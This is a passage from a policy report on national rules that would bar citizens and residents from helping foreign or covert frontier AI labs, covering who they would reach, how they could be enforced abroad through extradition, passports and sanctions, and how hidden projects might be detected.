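A US rule on citizens and permanent residents would cover most of the 18 people with American degrees, wherever they now work. Some were foreign students, and if up to three of the 18 are neither citizens nor permanent residents, the rule would cover 15 to 18 of them. It would also cover 5 to 13 of the 26 immigrants if between a fifth and a half of them have become citizens or permanent residents, for a total of 20 to 31 people.

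The table repeats the calculation for wider rules. It assumes that between 6 and 12 of the 18 researchers from "elsewhere" come from allies such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and that about half of the 10 immigrants from countries other than China do too.

| Countries with the rule | First degree from a covered country | Foreign students | Immigrants from other countries | People reached, per 100 |
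|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | −3 to 0 | +5 to 13 | 20–31 |
| United States and allies | 36–42 | −3 to 0 | +4 to 10 | 37–52 |
| United States and China | 65 | −3 to 0 | +2 to 5 | 64–70 |
| United States, allies and China | 83–89 | −3 to 0 | +1 to 3 | 81–92 |

The assumptions about immigration status are guesses, and the calculation ignores immigrants to countries other than the United States. Counting Chinese graduates who have become Canadian or Singaporean would lower the figure for a US-China rule. The data are also four years old. China's share of first degrees rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022, so it may be higher today.

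A more serious problem is that writing a conference paper is different from carrying out a large training run, and the labs that do the largest runs publish little about them. MacroPolo also looked at researchers whose papers were chosen for talks, roughly the top 2 percent of the field. Of these, 28 percent had American first degrees and 26 percent had Chinese ones. On those figures, a US-only rule would look stronger and a US-China rule weaker, though the two countries together would still account for more than half.

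On either set of figures, China's participation adds more people than any other country's. The allies also matter because they employ many of the people a foreign lab would try to hire next. A US-only rule would leave at least two-thirds of the larger group free to work anywhere.

A rule like section 744.6, which also binds anyone in the United States, would at first cover more people, about 44 of the 100, counting the American graduates who work abroad. But between 13 and 24 of those 44 would no longer be bound once they left the country, which is when a rule on foreign jobs is meant to take effect.

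Even the widest rule leaves out many people. If 10,000 people can contribute to frontier research, which is within Scher and colleagues' range, a rule covering 81 to 92 percent of them leaves out 800 to 1,900. A capable lab needs fewer people than that. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. DeepSeek built leading models with a team of that size, and a US rule on citizens would have covered very few of its members.

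The people left out would not all be equally useful to a new lab or equally willing to join one. Many have never worked on a large training run, and most already have good jobs. A government that recruited from this group might still get a project running, but the work would probably go more slowly.

### Changing status

People can also escape a rule by giving up the status that binds them, which is easiest for permanent residents. A Chinese engineer with a green card who moves to Beijing remains a U.S. person while the status lasts, but can give it up by sending a form to the immigration service. To renounce citizenship, a citizen has to appear before an American official, normally at a consulate abroad, and may owe a large tax if wealthy. Some citizens will still renounce, as the chairman of the chip-equipment maker AMEC did.

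Renunciation does not excuse earlier violations, as Daniel Gericke's settlement showed. But a ban on citizens would not cover someone who renounces before taking the job. Congress could extend the ban to former citizens for several years, as it did with former intelligence staff, but international law accepts a state's authority over its nationals more readily than over former nationals. A better basis would be a promise that researchers sign when they join a sensitive project, like the one the CIA required of its officers.

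A new nationality can also bring someone under a different rule. Chinese law does not recognize dual nationality, and a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and becomes an American automatically loses Chinese nationality. A rule like Announcement 62 then no longer applies to that person, but the American rules do. If both countries restricted help to outside AI labs, an engineer would gain nothing from the change. An engineer who instead became a citizen of a country with no such rule would escape both countries' restrictions.

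Dual nationals can be bound by both countries. A French-American researcher who has never worked in the United States would still need an American license for a restricted job in Paris, even if French law allowed it. Many people in this position may not realize that American export law applies to them. They are also hard for an enforcing government to find, since they can sign contracts and cross borders on their other passport.

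### D goes home

A US-only rule handles foreign nationals like D, who learned to train frontier models in California, worst, because those who leave are free to use everything they learned. There may be fewer people like D than the figures suggest, because most stay in the United States. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

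If D is Chinese and China has joined the agreement with its own nationality clause, D, like A, is barred from working for an outside lab in a third country. D could still join the Chinese part of a joint project. If D is Indian, the answer depends on India, which supplies about one in twenty of the leading researchers. India would have to decide whether to bar its citizens from some of the best-paid jobs in the world, and it might want a share in the joint project in return for doing so.

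If D comes from a country that refuses to join, no assistance rule applies after D goes home. The United States could limit what D sees in California, or offer D permanent residence and a reason to stay. Permanent residence would also bring D under the rule on U.S. persons, for as long as D chose to keep it.

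## How are these rules enforced against someone abroad?

Congress can make it a crime for an American living in Singapore to help a foreign AI lab, but the FBI cannot go to Singapore and arrest that American. International lawyers call the power to make rules prescriptive jurisdiction, and a state has it over its own citizens wherever they live. The power to arrest, search and seize is called enforcement jurisdiction, and it normally stops at the border. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the international court in The Hague held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission.

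A state can still punish citizens who are abroad by seizing property they left at home. Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive, moved to France in the 1920s and ignored subpoenas to testify in a corruption case. In 1932 the Supreme Court upheld $60,000 in fines against him. He stayed in France, but the government could collect the fines from bonds it had seized in the United States.

American courts will also try a defendant who was brought to the country against his will. In 1992 the Supreme Court allowed the trial of a Mexican doctor after US drug agents had paid men to kidnap him. But kidnapping an engineer from a foreign lab would violate the host country's sovereignty, and the diplomatic damage would probably far outweigh the benefit of stopping one person's work. In practice, an arrest requires the person to come to the United States or another government to cooperate.

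### Letters, employers and banks

The easiest tool to use is a warning letter. An agency that hears of a planned job can write to the person, explain the rule, and tell them to stop or apply for a license. No judge has to approve the letter, and it makes a later prosecution easier, because someone who has read it can hardly claim ignorance of the law. But the agency has to know who the person is, and the letter won't stop someone willing to ignore it.

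License conditions can be effective against companies. For example, an agency could approve a chip sale only if the seller promised to keep its American staff away from the buyer's training runs. The seller would have a good reason to comply, but the promise would not bind an engineer who had resigned.

Employers and banks can often do more to enforce these rules than officials can. A foreign lab that needs American customers may dismiss A, the US citizen who moved there, once its lawyers read the rule. Many foreign banks ask customers whether they are American, because a 2010 US tax law requires the banks to report Americans' accounts. The tax authorities can share only some of this information with export investigators, but a nervous bank may close an account without being asked. This pressure works only on firms that want to do business with the United States, so a state laboratory that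 pays its staff through a domestic bank can ignore it.

### Indictment and arrest

A grand jury can indict someone who is abroad if prosecutors show probable cause. Prosecutors usually have five years from the offense to bring charges, though in 2024 Congress extended this to ten years for violations of the main sanctions statute. Once a grand jury indicts within that period, the time limit stops running. Prosecutors can keep the indictment secret so the person does not know to avoid traveling.

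A federal court cannot begin a trial without the defendant, so an indictment may remain an unproven accusation for the rest of someone's life. Its main effect is to make travel dangerous. Agents can arrest the person at any American airport, and the United States can ask Interpol, the international police organization, to circulate a "red notice", a request for police in other countries to find and hold the person. Each country decides what legal effect to give the notice, and Interpol's constitution forbids the organization to act in political or military matters.

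A person wanted by one country can be arrested while changing planes in another. At the request of the United States, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, during a stopover in Vancouver in December 2018. She fought extradition for almost three years before American prosecutors settled the case. China detained two Canadians shortly after her arrest and released them on the day she left for home. Other countries will have noticed the risk Canada took by making the arrest.

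### Extradition

Extradition is the formal transfer of a suspect from one country to another. A court in the host country normally checks that the request complies with the treaty and local law, and a minister then makes the final decision. The United States has extradition treaties with more than a hundred countries, but not with China, Russia or the United Arab Emirates.

The greatest obstacle for an AI rule is dual criminality, the usual requirement for extradition that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Teaching a foreign company to train an AI model is not a crime in most of the world. Prosecutors can sometimes find a more familiar crime in the same facts. Canada did not have America's sanctions on Iran, so the case against Meng rested on the claim that she had deceived a bank about Huawei's business in Iran, and a Canadian judge accepted that fraud was a crime in both countries.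 A fraud charge would not fit an engineer who openly takes a job at a foreign lab.

Courts apply the test to each charge separately. The law firm Willkie (2025) describes a bribery case in which Spain's National Court allowed extradition to the United States on two of five charges. It refused on the three conspiracy charges, largely because the American file did not establish a conspiracy under Spanish law. Prosecutors in assistance cases rely heavily on conspiracy, the charge Allen Ho admitted.

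Free speech protections can also defeat an extradition request. Particle.news' *Spain Definitively Rejects Brazil’s Extradition Bid for Oswaldo Eustáquio* reports that Spanish judges refused Brazil's request because Spanish law protected what Eustáquio had said. C, who publishes a paper and answers questions about it, could make the same argument in many democracies. The argument would be less persuasive for A, who also writes code and starts training runs.

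Most treaties also exclude political offenses. Treason and espionage are the classic examples, because they injure a government rather than a private victim. In an AI case, the more U.S. lawyers stressed that A had strengthened a rival power, the more political the offense would look. The narrower exception for military offenses covers acts, such as desertion, that are crimes only for soldiers, so it would rarely help a civilian engineer.

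Some countries limit extradition further. Swiss law bars extradition for breaches of another country's trade or economic policy. In the 1980s Switzerland refused to hand over the commodity trader Marc Rich, whom the United States had charged with tax evasion and illegal oil deals with Iran. Rich never stood trial, and President Clinton pardoned him in 2001. France, Brazil and China do not extradite their own citizens to the United States, so A could gain protection by becoming a citizen of one of them. These countries may offer to prosecute A themselves, but only if their own law forbids the conduct.

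### Taking away a passport

The State Department can refuse a passport to someone with an outstanding federal felony warrant. It can also revoke the passport of someone who has not been charged with a crime if it decides that the person's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy.

The Supreme Court upheld that second power in Haig v. Agee (1981). Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany, had announced a campaign to expose CIA officers and agents, and the State Department revoked his passport in 1979. The Court ruled seven to two that Congress had implicitly approved such revocations, and that the government need only give its reasons and offer a prompt hearing after the revocation. The case would help a government that wanted to revoke A's passport over work at a foreign AI lab, though A could reply that Agee was deliberately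 trying to disrupt intelligence operations.

Revoking a passport leaves the person without valid travel papers, which may let the host country deport them under its immigration law without a dual criminality test. It does not take away citizenship or force anyone to come home. Revocation fails when another government provides new papers, as when Agee later traveled on passports from Grenada and Nicaragua. It can also leave people stuck in the wrong country. The United States revoked Edward Snowden's passport in June 2013, after he leaked intelligence files, and he ended up in Russia, which eventually made him a citizen.

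### Sanctions and export privileges

Once the President has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the Treasury can sanction people who meet the criteria in his order by blocking their property. This does not require a trial, and the Treasury needs far less evidence than a prosecutor does. Foreign banks usually refuse to serve anyone on the sanctions list. Sanctioning an American citizen raises harder constitutional questions than sanctioning a foreigner, so the Treasury would more naturally list the lab and expect its American employees to resign. Sanctions may have little effect on an employee who is paid in yuan and spends the money in China.

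The Commerce Department can bar people from taking part in exports for up to ten years after they are convicted of certain export or sanctions crimes. It can also issue shorter orders, without a conviction, to prevent an imminent violation. Either order bars a person from taking part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR. That could make A hard to employ at a lab that relies on American chips, but a lab that uses only chips made in its own country would lose little by keeping A.

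### Daniel Duggan

The United States accuses Daniel Duggan of helping to train Chinese military pilots in South Africa. Duggan served in the US Marines for 12 years before moving to Australia in 2002, and he later became an Australian citizen and gave up his American citizenship, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

*Duggan v Attorney General of Australia* (Stellios, 2026) lists four charges covering November 2009 to November 2012. Two are for violating the Arms Export Control Act, and each carries up to 20 years in prison. The others are for conspiring to violate that act and conspiring to launder money. Duggan denies wrongdoing. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Dan Duggan Has Just Spent His Fourth Holiday Season in Prison* reports that he maintains his students were civilians.

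Investigators noticed emails to Su Bin, a Chinese recruiter whom an American court convicted in 2016 over the hacking of defense contractors. A grand jury indicted Duggan in 2017. He had moved to China in 2013 and was still living there, according to Noovo Info's *L’Australie bloque l’extradition d’un ancien Marine vers les États-Unis* (2026). The indictment stayed secret until after his arrest.

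On August 31, 2022, the United States asked Australia to arrest him, and police did so on October 21, soon after he returned. The formal extradition request followed in December. A magistrate found him eligible for surrender in May 2024, and the attorney-general ordered it in December 2024. No Australian court considered whether he was guilty, because the country's extradition law leaves that to the American trial.

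Duggan's main challenge was that dual criminality required his conduct to be a crime in both countries when it took place. The Australian offenses the United States relied on came into force only in 2018, about six years after the alleged training ended. In April 2026 Justice James Stellios of the Federal Court rejected this argument. Under Australian law, the test is whether the conduct would have been a crime on the day Australia received the request, and he found nothing in the treaty that required an earlier date. He accepted that the treaty requires dual criminality, though not at the time of the conduct. The Star's *Former US Marine pilot loses appeal against extradition from Australia* (2026) wrongly summarizes the ruling as if the treaty did not require it at all.

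For an AI rule, an ally could therefore help even if it passed its own law after the work was done. If Australia banned help to outside AI labs in 2028, it might be able to extradite an American for work done in 2026, as long as the work was already illegal under American law.

The treaty also covers offenses committed outside the country requesting extradition. Australia must extradite for these if its own law punishes similar acts committed outside Australia. Otherwise, its government may decide whether to extradite. Officials advised the attorney-general that three of Duggan's four alleged offenses took place entirely outside the United States, but that the matching Australian offenses covered Australian citizens abroad. An AI law that applied to a country's citizens abroad would therefore bind those citizens and also strengthen the country's duty to extradite Americans.

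Duggan was still in Australia in early December 2026. On December 4 officers took him from prison to Sydney airport, but a Federal Court action stopped the handover. Justice Michael Wigney barred the attorney-general from surrendering him before 5 p.m. on December 11. Noovo Info reports a new argument that the surrender is invalid because Australia missed its 60-day legal deadline for removing him.

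Duggan has now spent more than four years in custody without a trial. SBS's *US pilot Daniel Duggan set to be extradited from Australia* reports his wife saying that the failed appeal alone had cost more than $500,000. An injunction has also frozen the family's home. Extradition can therefore punish someone severely before a court has decided whether they broke the law.

### Virgil Griffith

Virgil Griffith, an American programmer who worked on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, lived in Singapore. In April 2019 he spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang, although the State Department had refused him permission to travel to North Korea. US sanctions forbid Americans to provide services to North Korea without a license.

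Griffith said he had presented only basic information that anyone could find online. Prosecutors argued that he had agreed to provide a service by explaining how North Korea could use the technology to avoid sanctions and by answering his audience's questions. They also had messages in which he discussed arranging a cryptocurrency transfer between North and South Korea and acknowledged that it would violate sanctions.

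The government did not need Singapore's help to find or arrest Griffith. He spoke to the FBI voluntarily after the trip and let agents search his phone. In November 2019, about seven months after the talk, he flew to Los Angeles, where agents arrested him at the airport.

A judge refused to dismiss the case, and Griffith pleaded guilty to conspiracy in September 2021, just before his trial, so no jury decided whether a talk based on public facts was a forbidden service. In April 2022, the court sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine. CoinDesk's *Former Ethereum Developer Virgil Griffith Leaves Prison, Seeks Pardon* (2025) reports that he was released in April 2025. DL News' *Ethereum dev who gave lecture on crypto in North Korea released* says his release came with parole and work restrictions.

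Alejandro Cao de Benós, a Spanish supporter of North Korea accused of helping to organize Griffith's trip, faces American charges of conspiring with him. Spanish police arrested Cao de Benós at a Madrid railway station in November 2023. SpaceWar's *Spaniard accused of helping N.Korea evade US sanctions arrested* (2023) noted that Spain's government and courts would both have to approve his extradition. He was free a day later, according to NK News, and insisted that Washington could not force his extradition. Coinlive quotes his dual criminality argument that the American accusations "do not exist in Spain". He is still on the FBI's wanted list.

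His argument may be weaker for newer conduct. A 2024 European Union directive requires most member states to criminalize violations of EU sanctions. The EU has sanctions on North Korea but none on foreign AI labs as such.

### Bobby Fischer

Bobby Fischer, an American, won the world chess championship from Boris Spassky in 1972. In 1992 he agreed to a rematch in Yugoslavia for a prize fund of $5 million. The United Nations had just imposed sanctions on Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia, and an American order barred US persons from performing contracts that supported commercial projects there.

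Before the match, the Treasury wrote to Fischer that playing chess for a Yugoslav sponsor would support the sponsor's business, and that he could go to prison for it. At a press conference, Fischer took out the letter and spat on it. He won the match and about $3.35 million, and in December 1992 a grand jury in Washington indicted him. Spassky had become a French citizen, and France never prosecuted him for playing in the same match.

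For the next eleven years Fischer lived abroad, including in Hungary, the Philippines and Japan. The United States did little to stop him. In 1997, while the warrant for his arrest was still in force, it even issued him a new passport, which it revoked only in late 2003.

In July 2004 Japanese officials stopped Fischer at Tokyo's Narita airport as he tried to fly to Manila on the revoked passport. They detained him and moved to deport him to the United States for immigration violations, which avoided the question of whether playing the chess match was also a crime in Japan. Fischer went to court to block the deportation. In March 2005 Iceland, where he had won his title, made him a citizen, and Japan let him fly there after more than eight months in detention. Iceland did not extradite its citizens, and Fischer died in Reykjavik in January 2008 without having stood trial.

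### Comparing the three cases

| | Duggan | Griffith | Fischer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of arrest | Australia, where he was a citizen | Los Angeles airport | Tokyo's Narita airport |
| From conduct to arrest | About 10 years | 7 months | Almost 12 years |
| What prosecutors must prove | That he knowingly gave military training without permission | That he knowingly agreed to provide services to North Korea | That he knowingly performed a commercial contract in Yugoslavia |
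| Result | No trial after four years in custody | Guilty plea and prison | No trial |

The strength of the evidence does not explain these results. Fischer's case was by far the easiest to prove, because he played in front of television cameras after publicly rejecting a written warning. Griffith had an arguable defense but went to prison because he flew home. Duggan may have the strongest defense on the facts, if his students were civilians, but no court has heard it.

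Enforcement was not always quick in countries closely allied with the United States either. Japan let Fischer go to Iceland, and Australia has taken more than four years to decide whether to hand over Duggan. The delay is partly legitimate, because both men had serious legal arguments for the courts to consider. But similar delays would seriously weaken enforcement in AI, where a secret method can become public within months.

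The arrests did immediately stop the men from working. Duggan could not train pilots while he was in an Australian prison, whatever the courts eventually decided. If an AI rule is meant to deny a lab someone's skills, an early arrest may matter more than a conviction years later. But an innocent engineer could also lose several years in custody before a court rules.

### Counting prosecutions

Official summaries of export cases tend to mix people who gave advice with people who shipped parts, so counting assistance prosecutions requires sorting the cases by hand. The American cases described so far involve eight people: Vernon Edler, Allen Ho, the three men from Project Raven, Duggan, Griffith and Fischer. A ninth is Noshir Gowadia, an engineer on the B-2 bomber who helped China design a cruise-missile nozzle that would be hard to detect. He was living in Hawaii when agents arrested him in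 2005, and a judge later sentenced him to 32 years in prison.

None of these nine people has yet been extradited to the United States and tried. The government won lasting convictions against Ho, Gowadia and Griffith, all of whom either lived in the United States or flew there. Nine well-known cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that prosecutors succeed mostly against people they can arrest without extradition.

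Even a complete count of prosecutions would be weak evidence of how many people break the rules. Suppose investigators detect one violator in five and arrest one in four of those they detect. Ten prosecutions would then mean 200 violators. If investigators detected only one in fifty, the same ten prosecutions would mean 2,000. A high conviction rate doesn't help, because it covers only the people who reached court. Cases that reach court are also likely to be unusual, involving careless emails, American companies or people who talk to the FBI.

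### A and B in three host states

Suppose Congress has passed the illustrative AI rule, and prosecutors have indicted A and B for helping a commercial lab. A has moved to the lab's country, while B gives advice by video from somewhere else.

If A's lab is in an allied country that has no similar law, extradition will probably fail for lack of dual criminality. Australia's 2024 laws, for example, do not cover work for a commercial AI lab. If the ally has joined the agreement and passed a matching law, the lab's work would be illegal there, and the ally could close the lab and prosecute A itself.

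B could live in an allied country and advise a lab in a third country. To stop B, the ally would need a law against helping AI projects abroad, and few countries have such a law even for weapons projects. With one, its police could end B's calls to the lab on the day they arrested B, although a court might grant bail and the extradition could take as long as Duggan's.

A neutral state would be less likely to have a matching law and might see the matter as a trade dispute between larger powers. The United States could still revoke both passports and pressure banks. B would be more vulnerable than A, because B may have only a visa and no local employer to argue for keeping it. A works for a company that brings the country money and prestige, so the government might give A permanent residence or a passport, as Iceland did for Fischer.

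The state that runs the AI program would almost certainly refuse to hand A over. It could also pay A through its own banks, issue new travel papers and keep A's name out of public records. The United States could seize A's American property and make it dangerous for A to visit family or change planes in an allied country. Those risks would give some people a strong reason not to take the job. Once A has taken it, though, the indictment partly helps the program, because an engineer who regrets the move after a month faces arrest on the way home. Prosecutors could reduce this problem by promising leniency to people who return early and explain what they did.

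While working remotely, B is harder to find than A but much easier to arrest. B could move to the same state as A for protection, but would then be in A's position and would have to give up the life elsewhere that made remote work attractive.

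## Could such a rule keep experts out of a covert AI project?

A law against helping a covert AI project deters people only if they expect someone to find out. Virgil Griffith spoke at a conference and Bobby Fischer played chess in front of television cameras, but an engineer who joins a secret lab tells nobody about the job, and the lab's security officers help to hide it.

In his 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions, Scher plans for three kinds of violator. The most capable is a government with good security and perhaps secret data centers. The second is an established AI company, which has great expertise but usually obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic, who may act out of conviction and would probably make slow progress unless someone discovered a wholly new approach to AI.

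A rule on citizens' assistance would work best on companies, because their lawyers would read it. It might never apply to a rogue academic who works in their own country and helps no foreign program. It would not stop a government's own scientists, who would be working with that government's permission. It could only keep the government from recruiting people from other countries, including emigrants it wanted to bring back.

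### Watching people and watching chips

How hard it is to watch the experts depends on how many of them matter. Scher and colleagues collect several estimates.

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People critical to building a frontier model | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

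The smallest figure rests partly on a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. To estimate the number of company staff, Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 people credited on six well-known models and nearly doubled the total to allow for companies that publish no such lists. An intelligence service could follow a few hundred people individually, but not everyone who attends a conference.

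Chips are easier to count than people, but only in large numbers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers with around 10,000 H100s, while clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. Much useful research can be done on these small clusters. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) used the original papers to estimate the computing needed for 36 advances behind two leading models, and found that about half needed fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips, and their experiments took in total about 1/25,000 of the computation that the draft agreement would allow for a single training run.

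A covert program can probably hide its early research but not its largest training runs. Monitoring experts is most useful during that early research, when there may be no other detectable sign of the program.

Barnett's figures may make secret research look easier than it is. They cover only experiments reported in the papers, so they leave out failed attempts and whatever closed companies have discovered and kept to themselves. The amount of hardware used for a typical advance has also roughly doubled each year. If that continued until 2028, the median advance would take about 1,000 H100s, and chip inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the research itself.

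People also leave traces when they change jobs. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret program without anyone noticing, because there are so few of them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. The same clue would be weaker in AI, where a researcher who stops publishing has often just joined a company.

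### Finding a hidden team

Eight of Scher's 28 mechanisms for checking compliance concern covert projects. He ranks whistleblowers first, intelligence on known experts second, interviews further down, and sting operations last.

Scher would give whistleblowers anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for themselves and their families. He models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret weapons-style lab would pay no penalties, so governments would have to fund the rewards themselves. Scher and colleagues also warn that such payments may look like bribing citizens to betray their country.

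The chance that someone reports the project depends heavily on the size of the team. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report within a year is about 87 percent with 200 members and 18 percent with 20. A careful government would choose loyal people and keep their families close, so the true chances would be lower, but a small team would still keep its secret much longer.

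An assistance rule could discourage whistleblowers, because a foreign engineer who regrets joining a covert project has already committed a crime by helping. The draft agreement forbids governments to retaliate against whistleblowers, including through criminal charges, but it doesn't clearly protect them from prosecution for the research itself. A national law would need to grant that immunity explicitly.

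Intelligence officers can intercept messages, recruit sources, and search financial records for chip rentals or hiring. The rule would help them somewhat, because license applications and reports would show who has which skills and where those people say they work. Someone whose declared job doesn't fit their income or travel would stand out.

In interviews, inspectors would ask researchers whether they had done prohibited work, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country in the room. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. But questioning large numbers of people can lead inspectors to flag many innocent ones. Suppose 20 people are secretly working for a covert project, and inspectors correctly flag 90 percent of the guilty and wrongly flag 5 percent of the innocent. If they interviewed 5,000 researchers, they would flag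 18 guilty people and 249 innocent ones. With 70,000 interviews, they would flag the same 18 and about 3,500 innocent people. Polygraphs would not fix this, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

In a sting, officials pose as recruiters for a covert project and see who accepts. In one FBI sting, Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a nuclear scientist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told an undercover agent posing as a Venezuelan official that he could help Venezuela build a nuclear bomb. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2015. Stings can also make real recruitment harder, because engineers have to wonder whether a mysterious offer comes from the police. But stings catch people who respond to strangers, and a covert program may prefer to hire through old colleagues.

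Scher guesses that if governments made the research a crime, total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. He also assumes an international ban that scares off investors as well as researchers. One country's rule on its citizens would not have that effect.

Even if the guess is right, it matters how concentrated the remaining effort is. One to 10 percent of 5,000 company researchers is 50 to 500 people. Scattered among hobbyists and small firms, they might achieve little. But DeepSeek's papers named only about 200 researchers, so a single government that employed most of those remaining could run a serious lab.

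### The Khan network

Nuclear programs provide the best evidence on how long expert help can stay hidden. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and used them to build up the country's enrichment program.

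From about 1987, Khan and a network of foreign engineers and businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya was buying something close to a complete enrichment plant, with training and technical advice, and also received documents on weapon design. *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Brannan and colleagues, 2011) notes that Iran is believed to have received weapon-design information too.

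American and British intelligence had been inside Khan's network for several years before it collapsed. In October 2003 they had a German ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Libya gave up its program that December and handed over its documents. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, about sixteen years after the first sales to Iran and six or seven years after the dealings with Libya began.

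Pakistan pardoned him the next day and never let foreign investigators question him. One of his engineers, Urs Tinner of Switzerland, had supervised production of the parts in Malaysia and had also been informing for the CIA. A Swiss court convicted Tinner, his brother and his father in 2012, but none of them went back to prison. Informants and the interception of goods did far more to stop the network than the threat of punishment did.

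### Vyacheslav Danilenko

The Khan network shipped heavy equipment, which customs officers could seize. Vyacheslav Danilenko's case is closer to a transfer of AI know-how, because he reportedly gave Iran mostly expertise.

Danilenko worked for about three decades at a Soviet nuclear-weapons laboratory, where he studied explosions and used them to make synthetic diamonds. After leaving, he started a company in Kyiv to make tiny diamonds for industry. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group, drew on IAEA documents to report that his business was struggling by the mid-1990s. By their account, he contacted the Iranian embassy in 1995 to offer his skills, then signed a contract with the head of an Iranian center that worked secretly on nuclear weapons.

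From about 1996 to 2002 Danilenko worked in Iran, officially on a diamond plant, and lectured on the physics of explosions. The IAEA suspected that his knowledge also helped Iran develop a system for setting off explosives evenly around a sphere, which an implosion bomb needs. A member state had told the agency about a foreign expert from a weapons program. The agency also found that a measuring technique in one of his papers closely resembled one described in its information about Iran's system.

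In February 2010, a German newspaper described an expert like him without giving a name. The IAEA's November 2011 report mentioned a "foreign expert" but did not name him, according to RFE/RL. ISIS and the Washington Post named him. The public therefore learned who he was about fifteen years after he started and nine years after he left.

Danilenko denied helping with a bomb. According to RFE/RL, he said he had only taught Iranian students to make diamonds for grinding and polishing. The news agency IPS defended this account, pointing out that Iran has a large nanotechnology program focused on such diamonds. Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko Background Research and Proliferation Concerns*, replied that Danilenko's published work shows long experience with inward-moving explosions of the kind used in weapons. Danilenko told the IAEA he could not rule out that Iran had used his information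 for other purposes.

Albright and colleagues argue that he had reason to know, or should have known, what the Iranians wanted. The illustrative AI rule uses the same standard, and this case shows how open to dispute it is. They also say that every scientist they have found helping a secret nuclear program started by offering more harmless help. A covert AI program could easily copy this pattern by hiring foreigners to train a medical model and later asking them about larger training runs.

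An AI project that stayed hidden for only a tenth as long as Danilenko's work would have about eighteen months before discovery. In that time, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of five, even at the slowest rate Barnett cites.

### Paying people to stay away

According to Albright and colleagues, Danilenko went to the Iranians when his business was failing, so a good job might have done more to stop him than a law. Western governments had this idea soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. Over the next seventeen years it spent more than $800 million on roughly 2,700 projects, and more than 70,000 people received some of the money. Ukraine got a similar center in the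 mid-1990s, but by then Danilenko was already talking to Iran.

The best evidence on whether such payments work comes from Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Ball and Gerber still judged the Western programs a success overall, because scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to consider such work.

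The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that the survey covered twenty institutes, but that the atomic energy ministry refused to let the team into its own, which employed the scientists who knew most about bombs. It also reports that the State Department paid for the survey through its program for the Moscow center, to evaluate that program. The interviews took place between November 2002 and January 2003, according to *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, which appears to describe the same survey.

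Scientists who say they "would consider" such a move may never make it, and few of these scientists are known to have gone. The comparison between people with and without grants is also weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because scientists with good foreign contacts may have been both more likely to win a grant and less interested in moving to Pyongyang.

The Moscow center also had trouble showing whom it had kept from leaving. In 2007 American auditors found that more than half the scientists paid by a similar Energy Department program had never claimed any weapons experience. And the center needed Russia's consent. Schweitzer's *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds* reprints President Medvedev's decree of August 2010 and the diplomatic note announcing that Russia would withdraw.

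A big advantage of paid work over penalties is that it can reach D, the foreign national who learned AI development in California and went home, without extradition or a matching law in D's country. Grants also give the payer a reason to stay in touch, because recipients have to report on their work. But a grant won't stop someone from joining a covert program out of patriotism, and a government that badly wants one expert can always offer more.

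Paying AI researchers would also cost far more than paying physicists on collapsed Soviet salaries did. If governments paid 5,000 company researchers $1 million a year each, they would spend $5 billion a year, about six times what the Moscow center spent in seventeen years. Many of these researchers would find other work without help, so a cheaper program could concentrate on the few hundred who have worked on the largest training runs.

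Article IX of the draft agreement to halt frontier AI relies mainly on monitoring and penalties. Each member would set up an agency to keep in contact with researchers whose work is close to the forbidden areas, explain the rules to them, and punish violations. International officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighboring fields, and track their employment. They could also place American and Chinese auditors inside certain organizations. The article offers researchers no money, though Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow center as a precedent for paying them.

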